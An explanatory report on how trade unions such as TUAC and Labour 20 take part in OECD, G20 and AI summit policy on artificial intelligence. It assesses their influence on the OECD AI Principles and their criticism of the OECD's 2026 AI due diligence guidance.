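# Trade unions in OECD, G20 and AI summit processes on artificial intelligence

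## Who speaks for workers, and how their influence can be judged

Trade unions take part in international policy on artificial intelligence mainly through the OECD, the G20 and a series of government summits on AI. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a Paris-based group of mostly wealthy democracies that publishes economic research and sets policy standards. The G20 brings together the governments of the largest economies, with a different host country each year. The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and have since met in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Governments write the texts that come out of these meetings, and unions have no vote. Unions can submit demands, speak where a chair or host allows it, and lobby their own ministers.

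It is hard to establish whether union involvement changes an OECD, G20 or AI summit text. It helps to know first who is speaking, because the same few organisations, and sometimes the same people, appear under several names.

### The union bodies and their overlaps

A union member normally belongs to a union for one trade, industry or employer, and that union usually belongs to a national centre, a federation of unions in one country. Three such centres recur in debates about AI: the Trades Union Congress (TUC) in Britain, the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) and the AFL-CIO in the United States. The AFL-CIO had 65 member unions and 15 million workers in June 2026, according to the Maritime Trades Department's *Shuler, Redmond Reelected at AFL-CIO* (2026).

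The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) consists of national centres from most of the world. In 2023 the ITUC said it represented 200 million workers in 168 countries through 338 affiliates. Many European centres also belong to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which lobbies European Union institutions. According to the Canadian Labour Congress' *European and Canadian Labour Leaders Stand Together for Workers’ Rights* (2026), the ETUC and Canada's main national centre together represent close to 50 million workers, most of them in Europe.

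Global union federations organise by sector rather than by country. IndustriALL covers mining, energy and manufacturing, and its affiliates represent over 50 million workers in 140 countries, according to its *Global unions call for defence of democracy and workers’ rights at G20* (2026). Public Services International claims 30 million members in 163 countries. UNI covers service workers, and the ITF covers transport workers. A metalworkers' union can therefore belong to IndustriALL directly and to the ITUC through its national centre.

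The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) is the main body that speaks for workers at the OECD. It dates from 1948, thirteen years before the OECD took its present form. TUAC has 59 affiliated national centres in 32 OECD countries, plus five associated unions from non-member countries that work with the OECD. Their leaders meet twice a year in a plenary, which sets priorities and elects the president, vice-presidents and general secretary for renewable four-year terms. A small staff in Paris does the daily work (TUAC, *Your Partner at the OECD*, 2025). The affiliates represent close to 60 million workers, according to TUAC's *Members* page.

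About a quarter of those workers would be American, if the AFL-CIO's figure and TUAC's are comparable. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, is also president of TUAC. She opened TUAC's annual meeting with the OECD leadership as TUAC president in December 2025, according to TUAC's *Trade unions set out vision for shared prosperity at OECD leaders meeting* (2025). The AFL-CIO re-elected her in June 2026, and TUAC's *Presidency and Working Group chairs* page still listed her in both posts that July. The TUC's Geoff Tily chairs TUAC's working group on economic policy, and Candace Archer of the AFL-CIO is vice chair. TUAC (2025) also described Australian Unions, the public name of the ACTU, as a member.

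Labour 20 (L20) is a looser grouping with no individual members. It brings together unions from G20 countries and the international federations to address the G20, and has been active since the 2008 financial crisis. The ITUC and TUAC coordinate it. They also coordinate Labour 7, its equivalent for the G7 group of rich democracies, according to TUAC's *G7 and G20* page. The Council of Global Unions, another umbrella body, joins the ITUC, TUAC and the sector federations. It has existed since 2006, according to The Statesman's Yearbook's *International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC)* (2019).

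The membership figures cannot be added together, because the same American steelworker may be counted in the AFL-CIO's 15 million, TUAC's 60 million, the ITUC's 200 million and IndustriALL's 50 million. Endorsements of one demand by several unions are not several independent judgements either. When Labour 20 issued its statement to G20 governments in March 2026, TUAC's *G20* (2026) quoted support from the general secretaries of the ITUC and TUAC and from Shuler, whom it introduced only as president of the AFL-CIO. Shuler also holds office in TUAC, and the ITUC runs Labour 20 jointly with TUAC.

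TUAC draws its full affiliates from OECD countries, but much of the low-paid work of labelling data for AI takes place elsewhere. TUAC has still taken up the cause of those workers, most recently at an OECD policy dialogue on 3 November 2026, according to its *Technology and digital policy* page. However, many of these workers' unions are not TUAC members. The ITUC has a better claim to speak for them but has no comparable seat at the OECD.

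### Three kinds of access

TUAC has consultative status at the OECD, a recognised right to be heard but not to vote. The TUC notes that this status covers the OECD's committees as well as the organisation itself. It is useful mostly in the committees, because ministers meet once a year and mostly approve what officials have prepared, so TUAC has a better chance of influencing a text while officials are still drafting it. TUAC also takes part in the ministerial meeting, and its access to both does not depend on which country chairs that meeting. TUAC's *From billionaire taxes to quality jobs* (2026) reports that it put its case in every session of the ministerial meeting in Paris on 3 and 4 June 2026, where Tomoko Yoshino, a TUAC vice-president and head of Japan's national centre, argued that strong labour institutions raise productivity.

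Unions' access to the G20 depends on the host government. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, and each year's host decides which working groups meet and which outsiders they hear. TUAC describes Labour 20 as a formal engagement group, one of the non-government groups that advise the G20, but this status gives it no rights it can enforce against a host. South Africa, which presided in 2025, held the Labour 20 summit in the town of George alongside a meeting of the G20's employment working group, and sent a deputy labour minister to address it. The South African Government's *Deputy Minister Jomo Sibiya on Labour 20 (L20) South Africa 2025 Summit* (2025) describes the aim as a dialogue between unions and some of the G20's labour ministers. A year later the United States held the presidency, convened no employment working group and did not recognise Labour 20. IndustriALL reported that the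 host had shut Labour 20 out, in an article that still called it the "official" engagement group for workers.

The G7 shows the same dependence to a lesser degree. Under Canada's presidency in 2025, Labour 7 asked all year for a meeting of labour ministers and got a virtual one in December. Under France's presidency in 2026, the ministers met in Geneva on 9 June with Labour 7 and its business counterpart present, according to the G7 (2026) labour communiqué. The same unions made broadly the same demands in both years.

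Unions have even less access to the AI summits, which have no permanent membership and no standing union group. Union leaders attend only if the host invites them. The TUC and its allies complained of exclusion in an open letter before the first summit, at Bletchley. An invitation may also come too late for a union to influence the declaration, which is usually negotiated before the summit opens.

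The texts differ in what they commit governments to, though all are weaker than a treaty. An OECD recommendation, such as the one containing the 2019 OECD AI Principles, has no legal force, but governments that adhere to it commit politically to carrying it out, and the OECD reviews their progress. A G20 declaration commits members politically to what their leaders or ministers have agreed, but the G20 has no court or permanent staff to hold them to it. An AI summit declaration states the intentions of the governments that sign it.

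Unions still think such wording is worth fighting for because they can use it at home. TUAC helps national unions use OECD recommendations in their own campaigns. A government that has endorsed a recommendation at the OECD may find it awkward to oppose the same wording in its own parliament. How often this works is a separate question from how the wording got into the recommendation.

### Which risks are at issue

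The first AI summit dealt mainly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike older software, these models raise concern about catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or irreversible harm to society. People might cause such a catastrophe by misusing a model, for example to design a pathogen. It might also follow from loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Loss of control would not always be catastrophic. If a company could not shut down a misbehaving system for an afternoon, it would have temporarily lost control, but the damage might be trivial.

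Most union demands on AI concern algorithmic management or job loss rather than catastrophe in the sense used here. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, assess or discipline workers, and it does not require a frontier model. If a warehouse's scheduling program sets a pace at which people get hurt, the employer is fully in control of the program and could slow it down tomorrow. The workers' complaint is about how the employer uses that control. Job loss can happen even when an AI system works exactly as intended and injures nobody, for example if a bank uses one to replace half its call-centre staff. Even very large job losses would not be a catastrophe in this sense, because a government could still tax, retrain workers and compensate them.

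The categories overlap somewhat. Someone could argue that mass unemployment would irreversibly shift power to the owners of AI, and some measures serve several purposes, such as legal protection for employees who report dangers inside an AI company. But the categories still matter when reading a union text. In March 2026 Labour 20 asked the G20 for strong rules on AI "to protect jobs, rights, privacy and democracy". This is a fairly ambitious demand for regulation, but it is not a demand about catastrophic risk, so a summit declaration on loss of control is not a reply to it.

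### How to tell influence from agreement

Unions influenced a text if it would have come out differently without them. Nobody can rerun a negotiation to check this, so the evidence has to be indirect. The most useful questions are whether the unions made the demand before governments settled the text, whether the wording matches, whether another actor wanted the same thing, and whether people who took part in the negotiation credit the unions.

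Comparing the date of a union statement with the date governments published the final text can mislead, because drafts may have circulated for months. At the Labour 20 summit in July 2025, the South African deputy minister already described what the "anticipated" declaration of the employment working group recognised, including wage-setting and social protection. A union that first raised either subject at that summit would have raised it late, even though the declaration had not yet been issued.

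Shared wording is better evidence of union influence when the phrase is distinctive. Governments have put "decent work" and "social dialogue" (negotiation, consultation or exchange of information among unions, employers and governments) into international texts for decades, so another appearance is very little evidence. In 2024 the unions said in a statement, published by Scoop as *G20 LEMM Declaration Aligns With Trade Union Demands*, that a declaration by G20 labour ministers "aligns" with their demands. The points they listed included algorithmic management and workers' rights in AI supply chains, which are narrower subjects and therefore better evidence than the promotion of social dialogue, also on the list. Even so, the unions showed only that the declaration matched their demands, not that they had influenced it. Comparing texts can also miss influence. If unions persuade ministers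 to keep a sentence that one government wanted to delete, the final text will not show that they did so.

The most common reason to doubt a claim of union influence is that other actors may have produced the same result. A host may share the unions' aims. South Africa had made a fairer share of national income for workers one of its own priorities for 2025, along with inclusive digitalisation. Business groups also often agree with unions on some points, such as public money for training. The hardest case is the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, because it represents governments, employers and workers. Its director-general, Gilbert Houngbo, won a second term in November 2026 and has made the effect of AI on work one of his commitments, according to Xinhua's *Gilbert F. Houngbo re-elected as ILO Director-General* (2026). If ILO language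 on AI appears in a G20 text, it may result partly from union pressure in Geneva years earlier, without any contribution from Labour 20.

Credit from participants can settle doubts about unions' influence, but only if it is specific. On his first full day as OECD secretary-general in 2021, Mathias Cormann told the TUAC plenary that TUAC was a "valued partner", in a speech that the OECD published. A new official would be expected to praise a partner organisation, and the compliment doesn't refer to any specific text that TUAC influenced. Unions' own claims also call for caution, because their leaders have to show affiliates that the effort achieved something. Testimony from a negotiator who can name the clause and remember who proposed it is much stronger evidence, and a complaint about the clause from an employers' representative may be the strongest.

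A declaration can match a union demand without the unions having influenced it. Suppose the ILO uses the phrase "access to training for workers whose jobs AI will change" in a background paper in January, and the G20 host copies it into a first draft of the ministers' declaration in February. In March Labour 20 asks the ministers to guarantee exactly this. The business group also asks for training. When the ministers adopt a declaration with almost the same phrase in July, the unions announce a success. They made their request in good faith, but the phrase was already in the draft. Their support may have helped to keep it there, but the matching words cannot show that.

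Now suppose that the February draft had promised training and the July text promised training "on terms negotiated with trade unions". Suppose also that Labour 20 had asked for those words in March, nobody else had, the business group had objected, and a delegate recalls adding them after meeting union representatives. These six words would be much better evidence of influence than the whole of the first sentence.

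## How TUAC works inside the OECD, and what it gained in the AI Principles

TUAC's affiliates agree on a position, its staff argue for it in committees and expert groups, and union leaders present it to the OECD's leadership and then to ministers. Member governments then make the decision. On AI, TUAC has its best claim to have influenced the result in the OECD Recommendation of May 2019, known as the OECD AI Principles. Two people represented TUAC in the expert group that did the preparatory work, and TUAC published its demands while the group was still working.

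### From the affiliates to the ministers

The OECD's highest decision-making body is its Council, made up of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). Ministers take the ambassadors' places once a year. Most AI work happens below the Council, in the Digital Policy Committee, where national officials sit, and in the Working Party on AI Governance, which the committee created in 2022. The working party also consults ONE AI, a network of outside experts.

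TUAC takes part in the working party and nominates experts to the network. According to the OECD, a business committee, a civil society council and a committee of internet technical bodies have the same rights. Sarah Jameson, who leads TUAC's work on technology, belongs to the network's group on AI risk and accountability, according to the OECD's *Sarah Jameson* page. She used to be a lawyer and policy analyst for the New Zealand government.

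Union leaders can use their annual liaison meeting with the OECD's leadership to try out arguments that they will later put to ministers. At the December 2025 meeting, TUAC argued that regulation is an investment in shared prosperity and not just a burden on business. TUAC (2026) repeated the point in its written statement to ministers the following May.

TUAC's statement for the May 2024 ministerial meeting shows how the last stage works. The OECD circulated it to delegations as an official Council document, C/MIN(2024)18, numbered just after the OECD's own report on how governments had carried out the AI Principles (C/MIN(2024)17). This did not commit the delegations to anything in the statement.

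One chapter, "Humans in control of artificial intelligence", was mainly about control over AI at work and covered algorithmic management, surveillance, bias and the sharing of productivity gains. TUAC (2024) asked for binding legislation, arguing that technology companies' own published principles had not prevented abuses. It also asked governments to strengthen social dialogue and collective bargaining (negotiation between unions and employers that ends in a binding agreement on pay and conditions).

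TUAC took much of its evidence from the OECD, presumably because governments find it harder to dismiss research they have paid for. In OECD surveys, 85% of respondents in finance and 76% in manufacturing had reported that AI increased the pace of their work. A year earlier, TUAC (2023) had criticised the same surveys for covering only two sectors in a few countries and for missing anyone who had lost a job after their employer brought in AI. TUAC thought this made the results too favourable to AI. If so, a harm that still shows up in them deserves attention. But a faster pace isn't always a harm, since some people may have finished dull tasks sooner.

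Before the 2024 OECD Ministerial Council meeting, TUAC presented detailed comments at a consultation with the OECD and Japan, which chaired the meeting. TUAC's general secretary, Veronica Nilsson, then took part in the meeting with union leaders from Japan and France. In TUAC's *OECD Ministerial Council overlooks collective bargaining and social dialogue* (2024), Nilsson called it "a missed opportunity" that the ministers' statement had "no reference to trade unions, collective bargaining or even social dialogue".

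At the same meeting, ministers adopted a revised AI Recommendation that does mention social dialogue. This is most likely because the phrase had been in the Recommendation since 2019, whereas governments negotiate a new ministerial statement each year. The phrase would stay in the Recommendation unless a government asked to remove it, but adding it to the statement required a government to propose it and the others to agree. Unions therefore have good reason to concentrate on long-lasting texts such as the Recommendation.

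TUAC's demands to ministers have since become more specific. *Trade Unions Call for Worker-Focused Economic Reform at OECD Ministerial Council Meeting* (2025) asked for a legal obligation on employers to engage in meaningful dialogue with unions about introducing AI. In 2026 TUAC asked governments to make employers inform, consult and negotiate with unions over the development and use of AI at work. It also wanted companies to pay for retraining, and workers to have real control over their personal data. Only national laws could impose such duties on employers.

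### The business committee

Employers have their own committee, Business at OECD, which still uses the abbreviation BIAC. It nominates experts and attends the same working party as TUAC, so government officials who hear the union case on AI will usually hear the business case too.

The two committees sometimes work together. In June 2025 they held a joint roundtable on AI, productivity and job quality during the week of the ministerial meeting, just after TUAC's plenary. Government representatives and OECD researchers also attended. Liz Shuler, TUAC's president, argued that workers should help govern AI at every stage, because they know from daily use how the systems behave. The union side described two models. One was an agreement between the AFL-CIO and Microsoft to discuss what workers need from AI and give them a voice in its development. The other was Norway, where most workers have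 union representation and collective agreements can require employers to involve workers' representatives when they adopt AI.

At the roundtable, unions asked governments for rules on worker consultation, limits on the concentration of wealth and decent work throughout AI supply chains. They also asked the OECD to give countries concrete guidance. TUAC (2025) reported no commitment from business in return. Employers were willing to discuss AI with unions in front of governments, which is useful in itself, but the roundtable didn't show that they would accept a legal duty to negotiate. A company can sign a voluntary agreement like Microsoft's and still oppose a law that would require all its competitors to do the same.

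### Drafting the 2019 Recommendation

Before the OECD began drafting the AI Principles, TUAC (2017) argued, following an OECD conference in October 2017, that the principles of a "just transition" should apply to AI. Unions had developed this idea for climate policy. It means that a government that closes coal mines, for example, should also protect the incomes, rights and prospects of the miners and their region. Governments had already endorsed the idea at the 2015 Paris climate conference, so unions were trying to reuse accepted wording in a new field.

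The OECD's digital committee decided in May 2018 to set up an expert group on AI. The OECD lists 55 members of the group, of whom 33 came from governments or the European Commission. TUAC had two members, Anna Byhovskaya from its own staff and Christina Colclough from UNI. Kelly Ross of the AFL-CIO also contributed without being a member. The business committee had four members in the group, including people from IBM and Microsoft. Policy staff from OpenAI and DeepMind also sat in the group as invited experts, so business had more voices than its four official places.

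The group first met on 24 and 25 September 2018. In TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published after that meeting, the unions complained that many policy proposals on AI began and ended with education and training, while some of the debates ignored collective bargaining and funds for a just transition. They asked for:

- paid-for plans to help workers keep or change their jobs when AI alters the work;
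- a part for unions and employers in industrial policy, with collective bargaining to produce fairer outcomes;
- rules that keep humans in command, including a right to an explanation;
- checks on data quality, bias and security, and a discussion of who is liable for harm;
- union involvement in designing and overseeing training;
- compulsory simulation and validation when developers test AI;
- more public money for long-term research.

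The expert group held four meetings and finished in February 2019. The digital committee then drafted a Recommendation from the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Union representatives thus helped write the group's document, but government delegates controlled the later stages.

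Section 1 of the AI Principles contains five general principles for everyone who develops or uses AI, and Section 2 contains five recommendations to governments. The main labour passage is paragraph 2.4, in which governments undertake to act, "including through social dialogue, to ensure a fair transition for workers". Its examples are training throughout working life, support for displaced workers and access to new jobs. Governments should also promote responsible use of AI at work and try to have its benefits "broadly and fairly shared". Section 1 has two shorter references to labour. Respect for human rights includes "internationally recognised labour rights", and people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, "including in the workplace".

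### Whether the unions influenced the wording

The dates support the unions' case. TUAC had proposed a just transition for AI in 2017 and published its detailed demands six months before the committee approved a draft. Its two representatives were in the group throughout the period when experts could shape the text.

The wording matches the unions' proposals less closely. "Fair transition" is close to "just transition", and the adopted sentence links it to social dialogue much as the unions had. But paragraph 2.4 mentions neither collective bargaining nor a transition fund. This is a significant loss, because a government could consult unions, leave employers free to introduce AI as they liked, and still say it had used social dialogue.

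Other participants may have wanted the sentence too. Germany's member of the expert group, Michael Schönstein, worked in a federal labour ministry unit on digital work and society. Training and help for displaced workers would have appealed to many governments and companies anyway. The digital committee also consulted other parts of the OECD while drafting, and employment officials there could have asked for stronger labour language.

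The OECD thanked the whole group and listed trade unions among the sectors it drew on, but it didn't attribute any sentence to anyone. Colclough said in a UNI Global Union statement that she was "proud to have been part of this work", which confirms that she took part, but not that she wrote paragraph 2.4. The unions probably helped to get a fair transition and social dialogue into the text, perhaps together with the German labour ministry. The evidence for their influence is much stronger than for a union that merely welcomes a finished declaration, but it doesn't establish that the text would have omitted these points without them.

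### What the unions still wanted

On the day ministers adopted the Recommendation, TUAC and UNI published almost identical statements that welcomed the text and listed matters that needed more attention. TUAC's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a “fair transition”* shows how much more the unions wanted than they had obtained. The table compares their requests with the 2019 text and the revision ministers adopted in 2024.

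| Union request, May 2019 | Text of 2019 | Revision of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent algorithms, for example where they affect pay on online platforms | People should know when they are dealing with AI, and those it harms should be able to challenge the outcome; nothing on pay | More information for everyone affected, "where feasible and useful"; nothing on pay |
| Liability when machines harm workers' health or autonomy | Those who run AI should be "accountable"; no rule on legal liability | Adds responsible business conduct; still no rule on liability |
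| Protection of workers' data and standards for monitoring | General references to privacy and data protection | Privacy more prominent; nothing specific to workers' data |
| Action on bias in personnel decisions | General references to fairness, non-discrimination and bias | Still general |
| Union representation at the planned AI observatory | Nothing | Nothing, but unions had by then joined its expert network |
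| Stronger rights to bargain and to share in company decisions | Social dialogue and recognised labour rights | Adds labour rights to the list of risks; no mention of bargaining |

The general wording on bias and privacy in the AI Principles is weak evidence of union influence. The unions had raised liability, bias and data in September 2018, but almost any set of AI principles written in 2019 would have covered bias and privacy. The expert group also included the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group. The requests that only unions were likely to make, on platform pay and the monitoring of workers, do not appear in the Principles.

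The request for a seat was more successful. The OECD launched its AI Policy Observatory, an online collection of policies and data, in February 2020 together with the ONE AI network. According to the OECD (2020), Colclough spoke as a member at the network's first meeting. Including unions among many experts requires little of governments, whereas a rule on liability might have been expensive for companies.

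### How the wording reached the G20

G20 trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019, less than three weeks after the OECD had adopted its Recommendation. They attached a set of G20 AI Principles to their statement, which repeated the OECD's labour passage, paragraph 2.4, word for word apart from American spelling. This brought the phrases on social dialogue and a fair transition before governments outside the OECD, including those of China and India.

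However, G20 (2019) "supports" only the principles in Section 1. It "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without agreeing to them. The G20's support therefore covers labour rights and the right to know about AI at work, which are in Section 1, but not social dialogue and a fair transition, which are in Section 2. The ministers described Section 2 as guidance for policymakers to consider, and called the principles as a whole non-binding.

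G20 leaders welcomed the principles at their Osaka summit later that month. In a joint assessment, ITUC/TUAC (2019) counted this as one of the summit's better results, but regretted that the leaders' declaration mentioned neither a fair transition nor social dialogue. The assessment treated the principles as endorsed and did not mention the weaker standing of Section 2.

The two bodies also complained that nobody had involved Labour 20 in the process leading up to the ministers' meeting. The ministers' statement partly supports this complaint. In it, the ministers took note of Business 20's recommendations by name, but they thanked no union group and recognised the engagement groups only in general terms. The labour wording on AI therefore entered the G20 because Japan and its partners copied an OECD text, and it owed more to TUAC's work in Paris in 2018 than to any lobbying by Labour 20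 in Japan.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

Governments have revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 they changed only the definition of an AI system. It now includes systems that produce "content", which made clear that the principles apply to generative AI such as chatbots. A government could no longer argue that the unchanged labour passages did not cover an employer's use of a chatbot.

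The May 2024 revision was broader and followed a review in which the OECD sent a questionnaire to the government delegates in its AI working party. The OECD's report to ministers listed five main updates, none of them chiefly about labour. They covered disinformation, misuse, transparency, the handling of harmful systems and responsible business conduct.

A new safety paragraph says that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The wording is cautious, asking for such mechanisms only "as appropriate". OECD (2024) linked the change to the debate about humans losing control of AI, a key topic at the Bletchley summit the previous November. TUAC had asked in 2018 for rules to keep humans in command, but this may have had little influence on the paragraph, since the OECD cited the summit and TUAC's demand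 had centred on workers, explanations and not treating machines as human.

The changes on labour were small but real. Governments added social protection to the support for displaced workers, and they added the quality of public services to the aims of responsible AI use at work. They also added labour rights to the risks that organisations should manage throughout the life of an AI system. This last change probably matters most, because it applies to companies as well as governments. A firm that buys staff-scheduling software, for example, should now consider whether it infringes workers' rights and, where appropriate, work with its suppliers to address the problem.

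The change on transparency is harder to judge. The 2019 text called for people harmed by an AI decision to receive plain information on the factors and logic behind it, so that they could challenge it. The 2024 text extends such information to everyone affected and adds the sources of data, but only where providing it is "feasible and useful". An employer that refused to explain a dismissal could try to rely on those words, although a separate clause still provides for information that lets people challenge a harmful output.

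TUAC called the revised Recommendation a positive step and a starting point. It singled out respect for labour rights, social dialogue for a fair transition, and cooperation to improve job quality, all of which were already in the 2019 text. TUAC did not claim credit for the new labour wording, even though its representatives could attend the working party that prepared the revision. This may be modesty or an oversight, but it leaves no good evidence that unions obtained the additions. The digital committee approved the revised text on 4 April, before Nilsson addressed ministers in May.

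### Whether governments acted on it

Nilsson also urged governments to turn the Recommendation into regulation and asked the OECD to guide them. The OECD's 2026 guidance for companies did not fulfil that hope. The OECD's 2024 report gave examples of relevant national laws. France, Germany and Italy require employers to get worker representatives' agreement before using digital technology to monitor staff. Spain's 2021 "Rider Law" requires transparency about AI that influences working conditions. These laws come close to what TUAC wants, but the OECD listed them as measures that fit the principles and did not show that the principles had caused them.

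The OECD's later review, *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market*, covered the G7, the European Union and several Latin American countries, and found that governments deal with AI at work mainly through existing labour policies. This makes the effect of the AI Principles even harder to isolate. A country with strong works councils may regulate workplace AI well without consulting the Recommendation, and adherence may have changed nothing in countries where unions are weak.

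The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, offers an outside view of the OECD. Its Parliamentary Assembly regularly debates the OECD's work with members of parliament from other OECD countries. Marietta Karamanli (2026) wrote *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* for one of these debates, and the Assembly's political committee adopted her draft resolution on 8 September. She chose the subject jointly with the OECD and interviewed its staff, so the report is not a fully independent audit. As a French member of the Socialist group, she could also be expected to sympathise with unions.

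Karamanli's account of the OECD is mostly favourable. It describes a large body of research, including a programme on AI and work that began in 2020 with German support, and databases of policies from over 90 jurisdictions. The OECD estimates that the occupations at highest risk of automation make up 27% of employment in its member countries. Yet employment has grown most in the occupations most exposed to AI. Karamanli considers it too early for a clear estimate of the overall effect.

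Her report also gives context for two of TUAC's claims. In 2025 TUAC said that 90% of American firms used algorithmic management tools, which it described as automated systems that monitor and evaluate workers. The figure comes from an OECD survey of more than 6,000 middle managers in six countries. It is the share of American managers who said their firm had at least one tool for automating some part of a manager's job, with or without AI. In 2026 TUAC cited emerging ILO evidence that generative AI was reducing entry-level hiring. Karamanli reports that entry-level jobs for young people fell sharply in 2025, but adds that young people's situation began to worsen well before the pandemic, so AI cannot be the only cause.

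On policy, the draft resolution goes much further than the OECD Recommendation. It asks governments to have employers assess an AI system's effects with workers' representatives before introducing it, if those effects are likely to be significant. It also opposes leaving seriously harmful decisions on hiring, pay or dismissal entirely to an automated system. It explicitly mentions collective bargaining, as TUAC wanted OECD ministers to do in 2024.

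Karamanli's committee also wants the OECD to compare how many businesses and public authorities in each country have involved workers in introducing AI. The OECD already counts national AI policies, with more than 1,000 by January 2024, but this does not measure whether anyone consulted workers. TUAC could use the figures the committee requests to check whether governments that promised a fair transition through social dialogue have delivered it.

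## Why TUAC criticised the OECD's 2026 AI guidance for companies

On 19 February 2026 the OECD published guidance for companies on managing the harm that AI can do. TUAC had supported the project from the outset and commented on the draft, and its technology lead belongs to the expert group whose work the OECD drew on. TUAC called the guidance a missed opportunity on the day it was published. The disagreement has practical consequences because unions can cite the guidance in complaints against companies, while the AI Principles have no complaints procedure of their own.

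### How unions can complain about a company

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations from governments to companies that operate internationally. They cover human rights, employment, the environment, corruption, consumer interests and, in more detail since 2023, technology. Companies follow them voluntarily, although national laws impose some of the same duties. Each government that adheres to the Guidelines must set up a national contact point, an office that promotes them and handles complaints.

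According to the new guidance (OECD, 2026), any person or organisation can complain. The complaint goes to the contact point in a country where the company operates or is based, and it can concern the company's conduct anywhere in the world. A union in Kenya could bring a complaint in France against a French company. The contact point offers mediation, but both sides must agree to take part. It must publish a statement when the case ends and may add recommendations, but it cannot fine the company or order it to pay compensation.

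Many complaints concern due diligence, the steps a company takes to find, prevent and remedy harm that it causes or contributes to. How much the OECD expects depends on the company's involvement. A company that causes harm should stop and remedy it. One that contributes substantially to harm should end its contribution, remedy its share and press the others involved to act. A company linked to harm only through a supplier or customer should use its influence over that business, but it doesn't have to remedy the harm itself.

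### What the OECD asks of companies

OECD ministers asked for practical guidance on AI when they revised the AI Principles in May 2024. The OECD's digital and investment committees approved the guidance on 26 January 2026, and the OECD released it at the AI summit in India the following month, according to a notice from Australia's national contact point, *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026).

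The guidance covers almost the whole AI value chain, from data labelling and hardware to development and use. It applies to suppliers of data, computing power and money, to companies that develop and run AI systems, and to companies in any industry that use them, such as banks and supermarkets. The main exceptions are the mining of raw materials and the manufacture of hardware components, which the OECD covers in separate guidance.

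The OECD sets out six steps, which companies should repeat as circumstances change:

1. Adopt policies on responsible AI, make senior managers responsible for them and give staff a way to report problems.
2. List the AI systems in use, look for possible harm and examine the most significant risks in depth.
3. Stop or prevent the harm. If another business is causing it, use contracts or the prospect of future orders to make that business act, and end the relationship only as a last resort.
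4. Check whether these measures work.
5. Publish the main risks and what the company has done about them.
6. Help to remedy harm, for example through compensation, an apology or withdrawal of the system.

A company that cannot address all its risks at once should start with the most likely and most severe ones. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. The harm in question is harm to people and society, so a company cannot give a risk low priority just because it would cost the company little.

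Under each step, the OECD gives practical examples and lists matching provisions in other rules, such as the EU's AI Act. It warns that the examples are not an exhaustive checklist and that some will not suit every situation, so a company can skip an example without necessarily falling short of the guidance.

### What "risk-agnostic" means

The OECD states that the guidance "takes a risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen". Each company has to work out which risks matter most in its own circumstances, because the OECD has not drawn up its own list of AI harms with a recommended response to each. The OECD reasons that many other frameworks already describe AI risks, that not all of these risks are relevant to every company, that knowledge of them is still changing, and that later research can fill in the detail.

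This concern is reasonable, because a list written in 2022 might have said little about chatbots, and some companies would treat any list as complete. The OECD also planned to add detail online. AusNCP announced a tool, due in mid-2026, that would help companies understand AI risks and that the OECD would keep up to date. But a union bringing a complaint in February 2026 could cite only the published text.

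The views of the business committee, Business at OECD, are harder to establish. The OECD thanks both it and TUAC for reviewing the text but does not record what either asked for. Several passages protect companies' interests by allowing for commercial secrets, setting lower expectations for small firms and accepting that a company with hundreds of AI systems may be unable to consult people about each one. Employers may also prefer guidance that names no risks, since it gives complainants fewer specific points to raise. None of this shows that the business committee asked for the risk-agnostic approach, which governments may have chosen for the reasons the OECD gives.

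### TUAC's objections compared with the text

In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, TUAC's general secretary, Veronica Nilsson, complained first that the OECD had not set out concrete actions on specific risks. Unions had hoped to compare these actions with what companies do and work with the companies to close the gaps. Without such actions, TUAC considered the guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information". AusNCP, by contrast, called it the most comprehensive guidance available on managing AI risk.

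TUAC is mostly right on this point. The OECD suggests dozens of actions and reproduces a list of high-risk uses from the EU's AI Act and a G7 code of conduct, but it rarely matches an action to a risk. For example, the list includes AI used in "management of workers", but the guidance doesn't explain what an employer should do about it. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* makes the same criticism on behalf of a network of civil society groups. Its judgement is not independent, because OECD Watch had campaigned with unions for two years to strengthen the text. OECD Watch was still more positive than TUAC, because it thought the guidance covered matters that many other AI rules miss, and it advised campaigners to use the guidance in complaints.

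TUAC's second objection was that the guidance leaves out the many dangers AI creates for workers. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the guidance mentions the management of workers and people whom AI systems monitor at work. But it does not mention AI speeding up work or making hours unpredictable, even though the OECD's own surveys had found that AI often increased the pace of work. It presents workplace safety mainly as a benefit of AI, which can take over dangerous tasks. TUAC is also right that the guidance does not cite the ILO's Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work, which covers union rights, forced labour, child labour, discrimination and safety. It cites the ILO's declaration on multinational companies instead.

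The third objection was that the OECD had failed to acknowledge violations of labour rights in the AI value chain, or the use of AI against unions. This is the weakest of the five objections, because the OECD does state that services such as data labelling "have resulted in harmful labour practices". It also describes a hypothetical company that buys medical images from a supplier whose workers suffer mental harm from labelling them. The company is at first only linked to this harm, but may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying and does nothing.

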